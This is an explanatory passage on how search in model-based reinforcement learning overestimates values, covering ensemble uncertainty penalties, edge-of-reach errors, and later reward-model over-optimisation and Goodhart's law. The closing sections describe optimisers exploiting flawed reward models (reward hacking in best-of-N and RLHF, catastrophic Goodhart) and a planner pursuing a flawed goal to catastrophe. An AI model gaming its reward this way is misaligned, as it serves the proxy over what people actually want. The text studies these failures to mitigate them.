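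Some of the rivals' figures are uncertain. TD-M(PC)² and TD-MPC2 have identical scores and confidence intervals on four of the 13 tasks in the last column, probably because of a copying error. BOOM's results also vary with who ran it. It scored 306 at making a simulated dog run in Chang and colleagues' test, but *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) lists 653 after the same stated number of steps, using results that BOOM's developers released. That paper's method, PO-MPC, scored higher than BOOM on all seven of the dog and humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.

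Copying the planner also leaves substantial errors in the value function. On a humanoid running task, Ye and Elsheikh found that BMPC's value estimates were off by 76% on average after two million steps, and BOOM's by 29%. They blame the shape of the policy's action distribution. If a planner sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy with a single bell-shaped distribution may center it straight ahead. Their method, DPMPC, uses a more flexible distribution and produced more accurate values. The BMPC and BOOM figures are absolute errors, so they could include underestimation. They also don't separate the effect of this mismatch from ordinary estimation error.

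*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) changes the value targets instead. It computes them from the rewards the planner actually earned until the recorded sequence ends, and uses the learned model only after that.

### Averaging over depths and penalising uncertainty

BMPC's replanning creates another gap in the data because the system never executes the refreshed plans, as Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) note in *EfficientTDMPC*. If replanning exploits an error in the model or value function, the policy network learns to copy the resulting plan, and no new experience corrects the error.

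They made three main changes to BMPC. The first is to average a plan's score over every depth up to the planner's horizon, which they raised from three steps to six:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_k + \gamma^h \hat V(\hat z_h)\Big)$$

If the final state's value is the only one that is too high, averaging over six depths cuts the error's effect on the score to a sixth. It also reduces the credit for a real benefit that appears only at the last step.

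The second change is to average predictions from four dynamics models. The third, used only in replanning, is to subtract a penalty for disagreement among predictions from each plan's score. Pairing the four dynamics models with two value functions gives eight estimates of a plan's return, and the penalty is about 3.5 times their standard deviation.

EfficientTDMPC matched BMPC's final average score with 57% fewer steps. The penalty helped only on tasks that can end early, for instance when the robot falls, so Evers and colleagues used it only on those. This agrees with MRS.Q's results, where taking the minimum over all ten value functions helped least on the DeepMind Control Suite. In tasks that can end early, one overrated action can lose all the remaining reward, which may be why cautious value estimates help more there. Evers and colleagues' main experiments measure how fast the method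 learns, so they don't show how much each change reduced overestimation.

### Whether overestimation causes the loss

When Chang and colleagues let the planner act in place of MR.Q's policy network, overestimation rose and performance fell. The planner caused both changes, but this doesn't prove that overestimation caused the fall in performance. Part of the correlation could arise just because they measured overestimation as a percentage of the return. If the estimated value is 60 and the true return is 50, overestimation is 20%. If the return then drops to 20 for some other reason and the estimate stays at 60, overestimation rises to 200%.

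The experiments that changed how values are learned or used are stronger evidence. With ten value functions, taking the lowest of all ten estimates worked much better on Gym than taking the lowest of a random pair. In the BMPC experiment, the same imitating policy helped only when it was used in the value targets. Both results suggest that search does much of its damage through the value function. They don't show that the average size of the overestimation causes this damage, since overestimating every plan equally doesn't change which one the planner chooses. Taking the lowest of ten estimates also steers the planner towards familiar actions, which could help even if the average overestimation were harmless.

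On the DeepMind Control Suite, adding search lowered MR.Q's score from 0.84 to 0.65. The fix raised it to 0.81, so even with much less overestimation, MR.Q scored lower with search than without it.

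## Corrections to the model and limits on the planner

Taking the lowest of ten value estimates corrects only the last term of a plan's score. The predicted states and rewards can still be wrong. To address those errors, researchers lower the scores of plans that depend on doubtful predictions, restrict what the planner can choose, or retrain the model on more useful data.

Much of this work comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything in the real world during training. If the model overrates an action that the recordings don't cover, no new experience corrects it.

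### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of models that differ in their random starting weights and often in which recordings they learn from. Where recordings are plentiful, the members end up making similar predictions. Where there are few or none, training doesn't push them towards the same answer. Their disagreement therefore serves as a measure of uncertainty:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \mu_n(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\rVert^2}$$

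Here $\mu_n(s,a)$ is the average outcome that member $n$ predicts, and $\bar\mu(s,a)$ is the mean over all $N$ members. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with two slot machines, where the recordings contain only plays of the first. After training, the members' predictions differed roughly ten times as much for the second machine's payout as for the first's.

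Disagreement between ensemble members reveals a lack of data, but a model can also be too simple for its environment. Every member may then settle on the same wrong prediction, however much data there is. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a program walks down a corridor and wins a prize if it arrives when a light reaches full brightness. The light's next level depends on its last two levels, but the model uses only the latest, so it can't tell when the prize is due. It predicts an average of the possible outcomes, in which the two lamps that signal the prize are at a third of full brightness, a state that never occurs.

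The researchers wrote this model by hand to be the most accurate of its kind. When they used it to extend the training targets, even by a single predicted step, the program failed to learn a good policy, while Q-learning without a model succeeded.

Ensemble members also share errors because they have the same design and learn from the same recordings. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two members' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The shared part cancels when we compare members, so their disagreement is only about $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.9$, that is $0.32\sigma$, about a third of the real error. Averaging the members' predictions doesn't help much, because the average's error still has a standard deviation of $0.96\sigma$ with five members and $0.95\sigma$ with a hundred.

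### Penalising uncertain plans

An early and influential correction comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, who subtract the uncertainty from every predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

$\lambda$ sets how much predicted reward the planner gives up to avoid one unit of uncertainty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model puts a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states. As in the simulation lemma, each such mistake can raise the predicted return by at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. If $u$ is at least $\delta$ everywhere and $\lambda$ is at least $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the penalties cover every such mistake, so the penalised score is a lower bound on the policy's true return.

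That $\lambda$ is far too cautious for practical use. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals 99, so an error of 1% in the predicted probabilities lowers the reward by 0.99 per step, nearly the largest possible reward. Researchers instead tune $\lambda$ and replace the guaranteed error bound with a rough measure. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO originally used the largest spread that any ensemble member predicted for the next state. That spread mainly reflects how much randomness the member predicts in the environment, and later versions used disagreement between members and other measures.

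The delivery robot's choice between the doorway and the corridor shows what $\lambda$ does. Suppose the robot can also stay where it is, which the model correctly values at 4. Let each plan's total uncertainty be 2 for the doorway, 0.5 for the corridor and 0 for staying.

| λ | Doorway | Corridor | Staying | Chosen plan | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.90 | 7.57 | 4 | Doorway | 5.86 |
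| 1 | 8.90 | 7.07 | 4 | Doorway | 5.86 |
| 3 | 4.90 | 6.07 | 4 | Corridor | 6.76 |
| 8 | −5.10 | 3.57 | 4 | Staying | 4.00 |

The planner chooses the corridor when $\lambda$ is between 2.2 and 7.1. Below that range the robot gets stuck on the door frame, and above it the robot stays put, which is even worse. The correction also depends on the ensemble members disagreeing about the doorway plan. If they had all learned from robots passing through wider doorways, they might agree that the robot fits through this one. With an uncertainty of 0.2 for the doorway, no value of $\lambda$ would make the robot take the corridor.

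*MOReL* (2020) stops a rollout when uncertainty is too high. In the practical version described in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), if the largest disagreement between any two ensemble members exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to a halting state that it can never leave and that carries a negative reward. If the disagreement at a doorway exceeded the threshold, a plan that went through it would score very low, whatever the model predicted for the far side. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty has an advantage here because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

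Researchers still use both ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to controllers for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends uncertain rollouts in a halting state, with a reward of zero instead of a large negative reward. This deters a planner only where the predicted rewards for continuing are positive.

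Both corrections reduce overestimation caused by thin data, but they also lose good plans that lead through unfamiliar states. They do not correct errors that all ensemble members share. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the original versions of both assume a known reward function, so they do not correct a faulty reward model either.

### When a perfect model makes things worse

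If wrong predictions were the whole problem, a perfect model would solve it. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model in MOBILE with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. MOBILE was then one of the best methods that penalise uncertainty. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears and the result also holds for MOPO and similar methods. The table averages scores over three sets of recordings for each simulated robot, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert 100.

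| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 97.0 |

The cause is that these methods train a policy and a value function on short rollouts from recorded states, since longer rollouts would accumulate errors. Suppose the recordings cover the first 5 metres of a corridor, a robot can move 1 metre per step, and each rollout lasts three steps. The robot can reach positions between 7 and 8 metres only on the last step. The value at 8 metres enters the training target for 7 metres, but no rollout continues from 8 metres, so training never corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states.

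An error there can grow without limit. When training raises the network's value at 7 metres, the value at 8 metres will probably rise too, because the network represents the two positions similarly. If the value at 8 metres always stays 5% higher and there are no rewards, each round of updates multiplies both values by $0.99 \times 1.05 = 1.04$. After 100 rounds they are nearly fifty times as large. Meanwhile, the policy learns to head for the edge, where the values are highest.

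Two further results support this explanation. Value estimates exploded during training on a learned model without any penalty, even though the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. Rewards would have had to be around 100 million to produce such values. Training also collapsed in a simple two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics, and supplying correct values at only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, fixed it.

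On these benchmarks, most of the overestimation seems to have come from the value function. The uncertainty penalties seem to have worked largely by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recordings, where ensemble members also disagree. The paper's method, RAVL, drops the penalty on the model and takes the lowest of several value estimates, much like MRS.Q. It roughly matched the best penalty-based methods when it used a learned model, and it kept working with the true model.

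The RAVL paper describes the older methods as failing completely, which overstates the result for HalfCheetah, where one of the three scores rose slightly. The paper also notes that learned models are already very accurate on these benchmarks. Where models are less accurate, errors in predicted states and rewards could also matter, and RAVL would not correct them.

### The case for long rollouts without penalties

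If the final value estimate is the main source of error, a longer rollout can reduce overestimation because it relies less on that estimate. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 95% of an error in the final value remains in the rollout's score after 5 steps, 53% after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512 steps.

A longer rollout also adds more prediction errors. Suppose every predicted reward is too high by $e$ and the final value is too high by $b$. The overestimation over $H$ steps is then

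$$\frac{e}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^H) + b\,\gamma^H$$

This is a weighted average of $e/(1-\gamma)$ and $b$, and a longer horizon shifts the weight from $b$ to $e/(1-\gamma)$. Longer rollouts therefore help only if $b$ is larger than $e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $e = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the final value is too high by 50, going from 5 steps to 100 lowers the overestimation from 48 to 25. If it is too high by only 2, the same change raises the overestimation from 2.4 to 7.1. In a real model, $e$ usually grows along the rollout, which makes long rollouts less attractive.

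Ni and colleagues based their method, NEUBAY, on this idea. It trains 100 models and treats them as equally plausible versions of the world. Each rollout uses a single model throughout, and the policy is trained to earn the highest average return over all of them, with no penalty for uncertainty. The policy has a memory of what has happened so far, so it can identify which version it is in and adapt. A rollout stops early only if the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings, and many rollouts last for hundreds of steps. NEUBAY also rescales the signals inside each model to limit how far a predicted state can move per step, which keeps errors from growing exponentially.

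In the example of the two slot machines, a penalty can reduce the number of wins. Suppose the familiar machine pays out half the time, and the untried one is equally likely to pay out 80% or 20% of the time. Over 100 plays, a program with a strong penalty never plays the untried machine and wins about 50 times. A program that tries it for 10 plays and then sticks with the better machine wins about 80 times in the good case and 47 in the bad one, an average of 63.5.

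NEUBAY's results on 12 running, hopping and walking tasks show how much each choice matters:

| Version of NEUBAY | Average score |
|---|---|
| Main version | 80.1 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.2 | 80.4 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 73.1 |
| Penalty with λ = 5 | 57.4 |
| 20 models | 71.6 |
| 5 models | 65.9 |
| Rollouts stop at the most uncertain 1% of recorded steps | 45.1 |
| Rollouts stop at the most uncertain 10% of recorded steps | 22.5 |

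Stopping rollouts earlier hurt performance far more than a moderate penalty did. When rollouts were stopped earlier, value estimates also rose well above the policies' actual returns, which fits the findings on edge-of-reach states.

However, the results don't show that penalties are unnecessary. The best penalty-based or otherwise cautious methods had a higher average than NEUBAY on all four groups of tasks. On the mazes, the averages were 64.9 and 28.8. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with low-quality recordings or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one hopping task with narrow recordings, but lowered its scores on the mazes. The best $\lambda$ varied between tasks. Researchers usually find it by testing policies in the real environment, as Ni and colleagues did for NEUBAY's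 settings, but that isn't possible when only recordings are available.

Long rollouts reduce errors in the final value but do not correct errors that all 100 models share. The drawback is that the program has to experiment after training. For safety-critical uses, the paper suggests bringing the penalty back.

### Lower discount factors and noisier plans

Older work mostly recommends the opposite, a shorter horizon. In the 2015 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, planners with little data did better with a lower discount factor. Their full bound also includes the cost of ignoring distant rewards, which Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate as

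$$\frac{\gamma - \gamma'}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}\,R_{\max}$$

where $\gamma$ is the task's discount factor and $\gamma'$ the lower one that the planner uses. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 shrinks the factor that multiplies model error from 10,000 to 100. But the planner may lose up to 90 of a possible return of 100. For example, a reward of 10 that is 20 steps away is worth 8.2 now at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.12 at 0.8. At 0.8, the planner would take an immediate reward of 1 instead, even if its model were perfect.

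The bound is too loose to set $\gamma'$ in practice. For small random problems with 10 states, Arumugam and colleagues found that following it would mean ignoring all future rewards until there are about 50,000 samples of every action in every state. In their experiments, intermediate discount factors already worked best with 5 to 50 recordings of ten steps each.

They also tried making the planner assume that some of its actions would be random. A plan that exploits a flaw in the model often needs an exact sequence of actions, so random actions make it less rewarding. Again, a moderate amount of randomness gave the best results, and the best amount fell as the data increased. Ha and Schmidhuber's noisier version of Doom worked in a similar way.

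A short theorem shows that, under any such limit, planning in the model loses at most the return lost by excluding the best policy, plus twice the model's largest error on any policy still allowed. Tightening the limit raises the first term and lowers the second. It doesn't improve the model, so the model's return estimates for the remaining policies can still be wrong.

### Horizons that depend on the state

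A single horizon for a whole environment has to be short enough for the region the model predicts worst. The safe horizon that Bhamidipaty and colleagues derived has this weakness too. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lets the horizon vary from state to state. The method measures the model's one-step error on real transitions and treats it as a reward. A second network then learns how much error builds up over the next $h$ steps from each state, as a value function learns future reward. The final estimate is a weighted average of the values from all horizons, and a horizon's weight shrinks exponentially as its predicted error grows.

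At a temperature setting of 1, for instance, errors of 0, 1, 2 and 4 over 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps would give weights of 66%, 24%, 9% and 1%. With a perfect model each horizon would get 25%, so the method wouldn't fully use the longest rollout even though it would be accurate. In a test in a maze of four rooms, the model was perfect in three rooms and entirely wrong in the fourth. Training with a fixed horizon diverged, while the adaptive version learned better than both the fixed version and a method without a model. The adaptive method can measure errors only where it has real transitions, so it provides little information about the model's errors on actions nobody has tried.

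Talvitie and colleagues found that how a program measures the model's error also matters. In their corridor, the model was always unsure about the light, but this rarely affected the program's best action. A program that judged the model by its uncertainty about the next state hardly used it and did no better than Q-learning. The model became useful again when the program judged it by how much the resulting training targets varied.

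This measure failed on a version in which ten lamps, instead of two, signaled the prize. Under the model, the probability of winning was 1 in 59,049, so the targets hardly varied, although the model was as inadequate as before. The researchers therefore proposed calculating the full range of possible targets, however improbable, and this reliably supported planning.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

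A planner can also avoid unfamiliar actions directly. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, use a planner that picks action $a$ in scene $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \hat\pi_b(a \mid x)\, e^{\hat u(x,a)/\beta}$$

where $\hat\pi_b$ is how often the recordings contain that action in such a scene and $\hat u$ is the score the model predicts for it. A large $\beta$ makes the planner copy the recordings, and a $\beta$ near zero makes it take the action with the highest score. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect on tree search.

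Suppose the usual action makes up 99% of the recordings and scores 0.5, while a rare one makes up 1% and scores 0.9. The planner picks the rare action 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, 36% at 0.1 and 97% at 0.05. It never picks an action that isn't in the recordings, however high the score. This protects the planner from wild overestimates of unrecorded actions, but also rules out any good ones and doesn't help with errors on common actions.

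### Retraining where the planner acts

None of these corrections makes the model more accurate on the plans that matter most. Kim and colleagues try to do that. Their analysis bounds regret by the model's average error on the recordings, multiplied by a measure of how far the planner's actions differ from the recorded ones. If a planner always takes an action that makes up a share $p$ of the recordings, the average error on that action can be up to $1/\sqrt p$ times the overall average. This factor is 2 for an action that makes up a quarter of the recordings and about 14 for one that makes up 0.5%.

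The researchers compared three remedies:

- Reweighting gives rarely recorded actions more weight in training, up to a cap, as if the recordings had covered all actions evenly.
- Retargeting then continues training with weights that match the planner's own choices, so that the model is most accurate where the planner acts.
- Data collection carries out actions that are missing from the recordings and retrains the model on the new video clips.

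In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to push a block to a target. The planner chose one action per scene, and regret ran from 0 for the best available action to 1 for a random one. When 5% of the training clips departed from a default action, reweighting lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and retargeting lowered it further to 0.14. When only 0.5% did, neither helped, and regret stayed above 0.7. Reweighting also makes the model noisier, because it lets a few clips dominate training. On another task, in which an arm pushes a block by contact, reweighting raised regret.

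With so few unusual clips, collecting new ones was the remedy that worked. Every strategy below had a budget of 300 clips.

| Where the new clips came from | Regret |
|---|---|
| Actions that the recordings lacked | 0.29–0.30 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranked best | 0.34 |
| Actions the model was most uncertain about | 0.38 |
| The same source as the original recordings | 0.38 |
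| The planner's own choices | 0.41 |

The planner's own choices did worst, probably because this planner stays close to the recorded actions and rarely tries new ones. Choosing by uncertainty did worse than spreading the clips evenly. A video model's uncertainty can be low even for actions that are rare in its training data, and in such cases it is a poor guide to where more data is needed.

This result weakens the case for a popular approach but doesn't refute it. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses ensemble disagreement twice. Its planner looks several steps ahead and subtracts the disagreement from a plan's score when it generates training rollouts, but adds it when it chooses actions in the real environment. The program therefore learns from more reliable predictions and collects data where both reward and uncertainty are high. This improved performance over earlier model-based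 methods by 17% on one set of simulated robots and 33% on another. Those robots could keep collecting data throughout training, whereas Kim and colleagues had a single small data budget.

Kim and colleagues' method, CURE, chooses between remedies using a certificate calculated from the training data. The certificate is the planner's predicted advantage over each fixed action, minus an allowance for model error and missing data. If the certificate fails, CURE collects clips. If it passes, CURE picks the best of the standard, reweighted and retargeted models and generates more rollouts for actions that are nearly tied. On the block-pushing task, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others.

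The table compares CURE with pessimistic rules on four tasks, one of which uses video of a real robot. For the robot task, a separate model scored the actions because nobody could go back and try them. In the first column, every row except the first includes 300 new clips.

| Method | 0.5% unusual clips | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Standard model with new clips | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
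| Penalty on the spread of one model's rollouts | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Lower bound from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The penalty did no better than the standard model with the same clips, perhaps because the standard planner already favours recorded actions. New clips account for most of the improvement in the first column. Collecting them requires real trials, which may be slow or dangerous, and retraining can't fix a model that is too simple for its task. The planner also chose only one action per scene, so the experiment doesn't test long action sequences, where errors accumulate.

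The benefit of a larger search also depended on the data. On the block-pushing task with 5% unusual clips, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the retargeted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18 and the standard model's from 0.45 to 0.30. When 0.5% of the clips were unusual, the standard model's regret was 0.75 with 16 candidates and 0.77 with 128.

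## What this means for planners given human goals

A planner can predict every outcome correctly and still choose a bad plan, because its score may not match what people want. People can rarely write a formula for a good outcome, so engineers give the planner a learned substitute. This might be an encoded goal image, a network that checks whether an outcome fits a written instruction, or a reward model, which is a network trained on examples to predict which outcomes people prefer. The substitute has its own errors, and search selects for them as it does for the world model's errors.

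### Outcome error and goal error

Let $\hat x$ be the outcome that the world model predicts for a plan and $x$ the outcome that really follows. Let $V(x)$ be the value people would place on the real outcome, and $\hat G$ the learned stand-in. The planner's score is then

$$\hat G(\hat x) = V(x) + \underbrace{\hat G(\hat x) - \hat G(x)}_{\text{outcome error}} + \underbrace{\hat G(x) - V(x)}_{\text{goal error}}$$

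Outcome error is the part of the predicted score that comes from predicting the wrong outcome, and it equals overestimation. Goal error is the amount by which the stand-in goal overrates the real outcome. Measuring overestimation can't detect goal error, because the predicted score and the earned score both include it.

Suppose a household robot has to tidy a room, and a network rates its plans from a picture of the finished room.

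| Plan | Value to people | Outcome error | Goal error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put everything in the cupboards | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Pile everything on a weak shelf | 3 | +7 | 0 | 10 |
| Push everything under the bed | 2 | 0 | +7 | 9 |

The world model doesn't predict that the shelf will collapse, so the robot picks the shelf. With a perfect world model, the shelf's predicted score drops to 3, and the robot instead pushes everything under the bed, which people like even less. That plan's predicted and earned scores are both 9, so overestimation is zero.

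A perfect world model would usually help more than this. Suppose the value and the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation 1, and the planner picks the best of 1,000 plans.

| Errors in the score | Winning score | Value of the winner | Its outcome error | Its goal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and goal | 5.61 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Goal only | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0 | 2.29 |
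| None | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the outcome error raises the chosen plan's value from 1.87 to 2.29 and its goal error by the same amount, because the search then selects only for value and goal error.

### Goodhart's law and Goodhart's Curse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The essay *Goodhart’s Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers per line of code. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the essay's title as a term for the combination of this law and the optimizer's curse. If $U$ is a stand-in for the true goal $V$, searching for a high $U$ also finds places where $U$ exceeds $V$, even if the search doesn't favour errors as such.

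*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the stand-in equals the goal plus noise, as in the table of 1,000 plans. Bayesian shrinkage can correct the forecast if we know how noisy each score is.

In the extremal form, the stand-in tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Suppose the robot's room holds 30 objects, 10 of which are clutter. People gain 1 point for each piece of clutter removed and lose 2 points for each useful object removed. The rating network learned from rooms that had lost only clutter, so it adds 1 point for every missing object. It gives an empty room a score of 30, but the room's value to people is $10 - 40 = -30$. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor wouldn't help, because emptier rooms would still score higher.

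In the causal form of Goodhart's law, raising the measure doesn't advance the goal because the measure doesn't cause the goal. A robot asked to tidy a room might buy flowers if the tidy rooms in its training pictures often had flowers in them. In the adversarial form, other agents manipulate the measure on purpose.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that, roughly, the regressional form of Goodhart's law appears first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial forms. This is an informal argument, but if it's right, a proxy could pass every test with a small search and still fail with a large one.

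### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Most measurements of goal error come from language models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates $N$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it rates highest. The reward model rates finished answers rather than predicted ones, so these experiments largely isolate goal error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, notes that the method needs no extra training, but that a larger $N$ makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

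*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for this research. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much. The researchers trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold reward rose at first, then stalled or fell, with both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

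They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimised model answers exactly as the original did and grows as the two differ. For best-of-N sampling it is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

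where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for instance, the peak is at a divergence of 20, and the whole gain is gone at 148.

That work used older models, but later work found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to results from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

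In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 answers. The standard model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model rated the standard model's picks lowest. Ha and Schmidhuber's learned Doom game had shown the same reversal.

How much search can a given amount of preference data support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit. Suppose the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, a share $p$ of the answers suits any given prompt, and the data consist of $M$ comparisons between two answers. A policy whose divergence from the original is at most $K$ can then raise the gold reward by at most

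$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term limits how much a policy can gain by departing only slightly from the original, regardless of how much information it has. The second term comes from the data, because the comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and provide no information about the rest. The optimizer's curse formula bounds how far the best of the covered answers can exceed the average.

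The data limit therefore rises slowly as comparisons are added. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, choosing among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold reward grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, though $\ln M$ fitted that proxy almost as well ($R^2 = 0.990$). The theorem gives only a ceiling, so it doesn't predict how far the reward falls when search goes beyond what the data support.

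All these experiments measure goal error against a gold model, so they can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. If both overrate long answers, for example, the measured goal error doesn't include that shared overestimate.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) defines "rent" as proxy reward minus gold reward, which is the goal error if the gold model stands in for people. It also gives a way to measure how rent changes with more search that takes little compute. The researchers score 256 answers once with both models and sort them by proxy reward. If $n$ of these answers are drawn at random, the one at rank $i$ from the bottom has probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{256}{n}$ of being the best-of-$n$ pick, so these scores give the expected rent for every $n$ up to 256. With only four answers and $n = 2$, the probabilities from lowest rank to highest would be 0, 1/6,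 1/3 and 1/2.

Limiting the search doesn't always prevent over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with a few possible outputs, where the original policy earns a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, optimising against it raises the true reward to 0.67, but stronger optimisation lowers it to 0.40. A method that can change the policy only within a limited range ends at 0.60. When the proxy instead overrates a bad output close to the original behaviour, the limited method reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04.

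### When a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour fails

Developers usually try to control goal error by subtracting a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour, much as Kim and colleagues' planner stays close to recorded actions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's success depends on how common very large errors are. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error.

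If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can act like the original policy almost all the time and occasionally produce an output with an enormous error. Suppose the original policy's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a new policy produces outputs with errors that large with probability $10/t$. Those outputs add at least 10 to the new policy's average reward.

| Size of the error $t$ | How often the new policy produces it | KL divergence | Gain in average reward | Largest possible gain with normal errors |
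|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | At least 10 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | At least 10 | 0.07 |

The last column assumes errors with standard deviation 1 and the same divergence. As $t$ grows, the penalty in the heavy-tailed case shrinks towards zero while the reward stays high. The true value hardly changes, because the policy almost always behaves as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

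If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the result reverses, and weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. But Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. The heavy-tail theorem shows only that bad policies with a small penalty exist, and training may not find them. A reward with an upper limit rules out this failure, though other goal errors can remain.

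To see which case applies, they measured two open reward models. On 16,000 ordinary answers, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These models therefore looked light-tailed, but reward models trained since 2024 could behave differently.

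*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking how well a reward model's top scores are calibrated before deploying the model with best-of-N sampling. The check needs an independent source of true ratings.

### A perfect world model with an imperfect goal

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows exactly where every plan will lead but maximises a flawed stand-in for the goal. The paper compares this agent with two baselines. The first knows nothing about the world or the goal, and usually achieves little and does little harm. The second knows the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, and can rearrange the world in ways people would hate. The paper defines a catastrophe as any result below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between these baselines.

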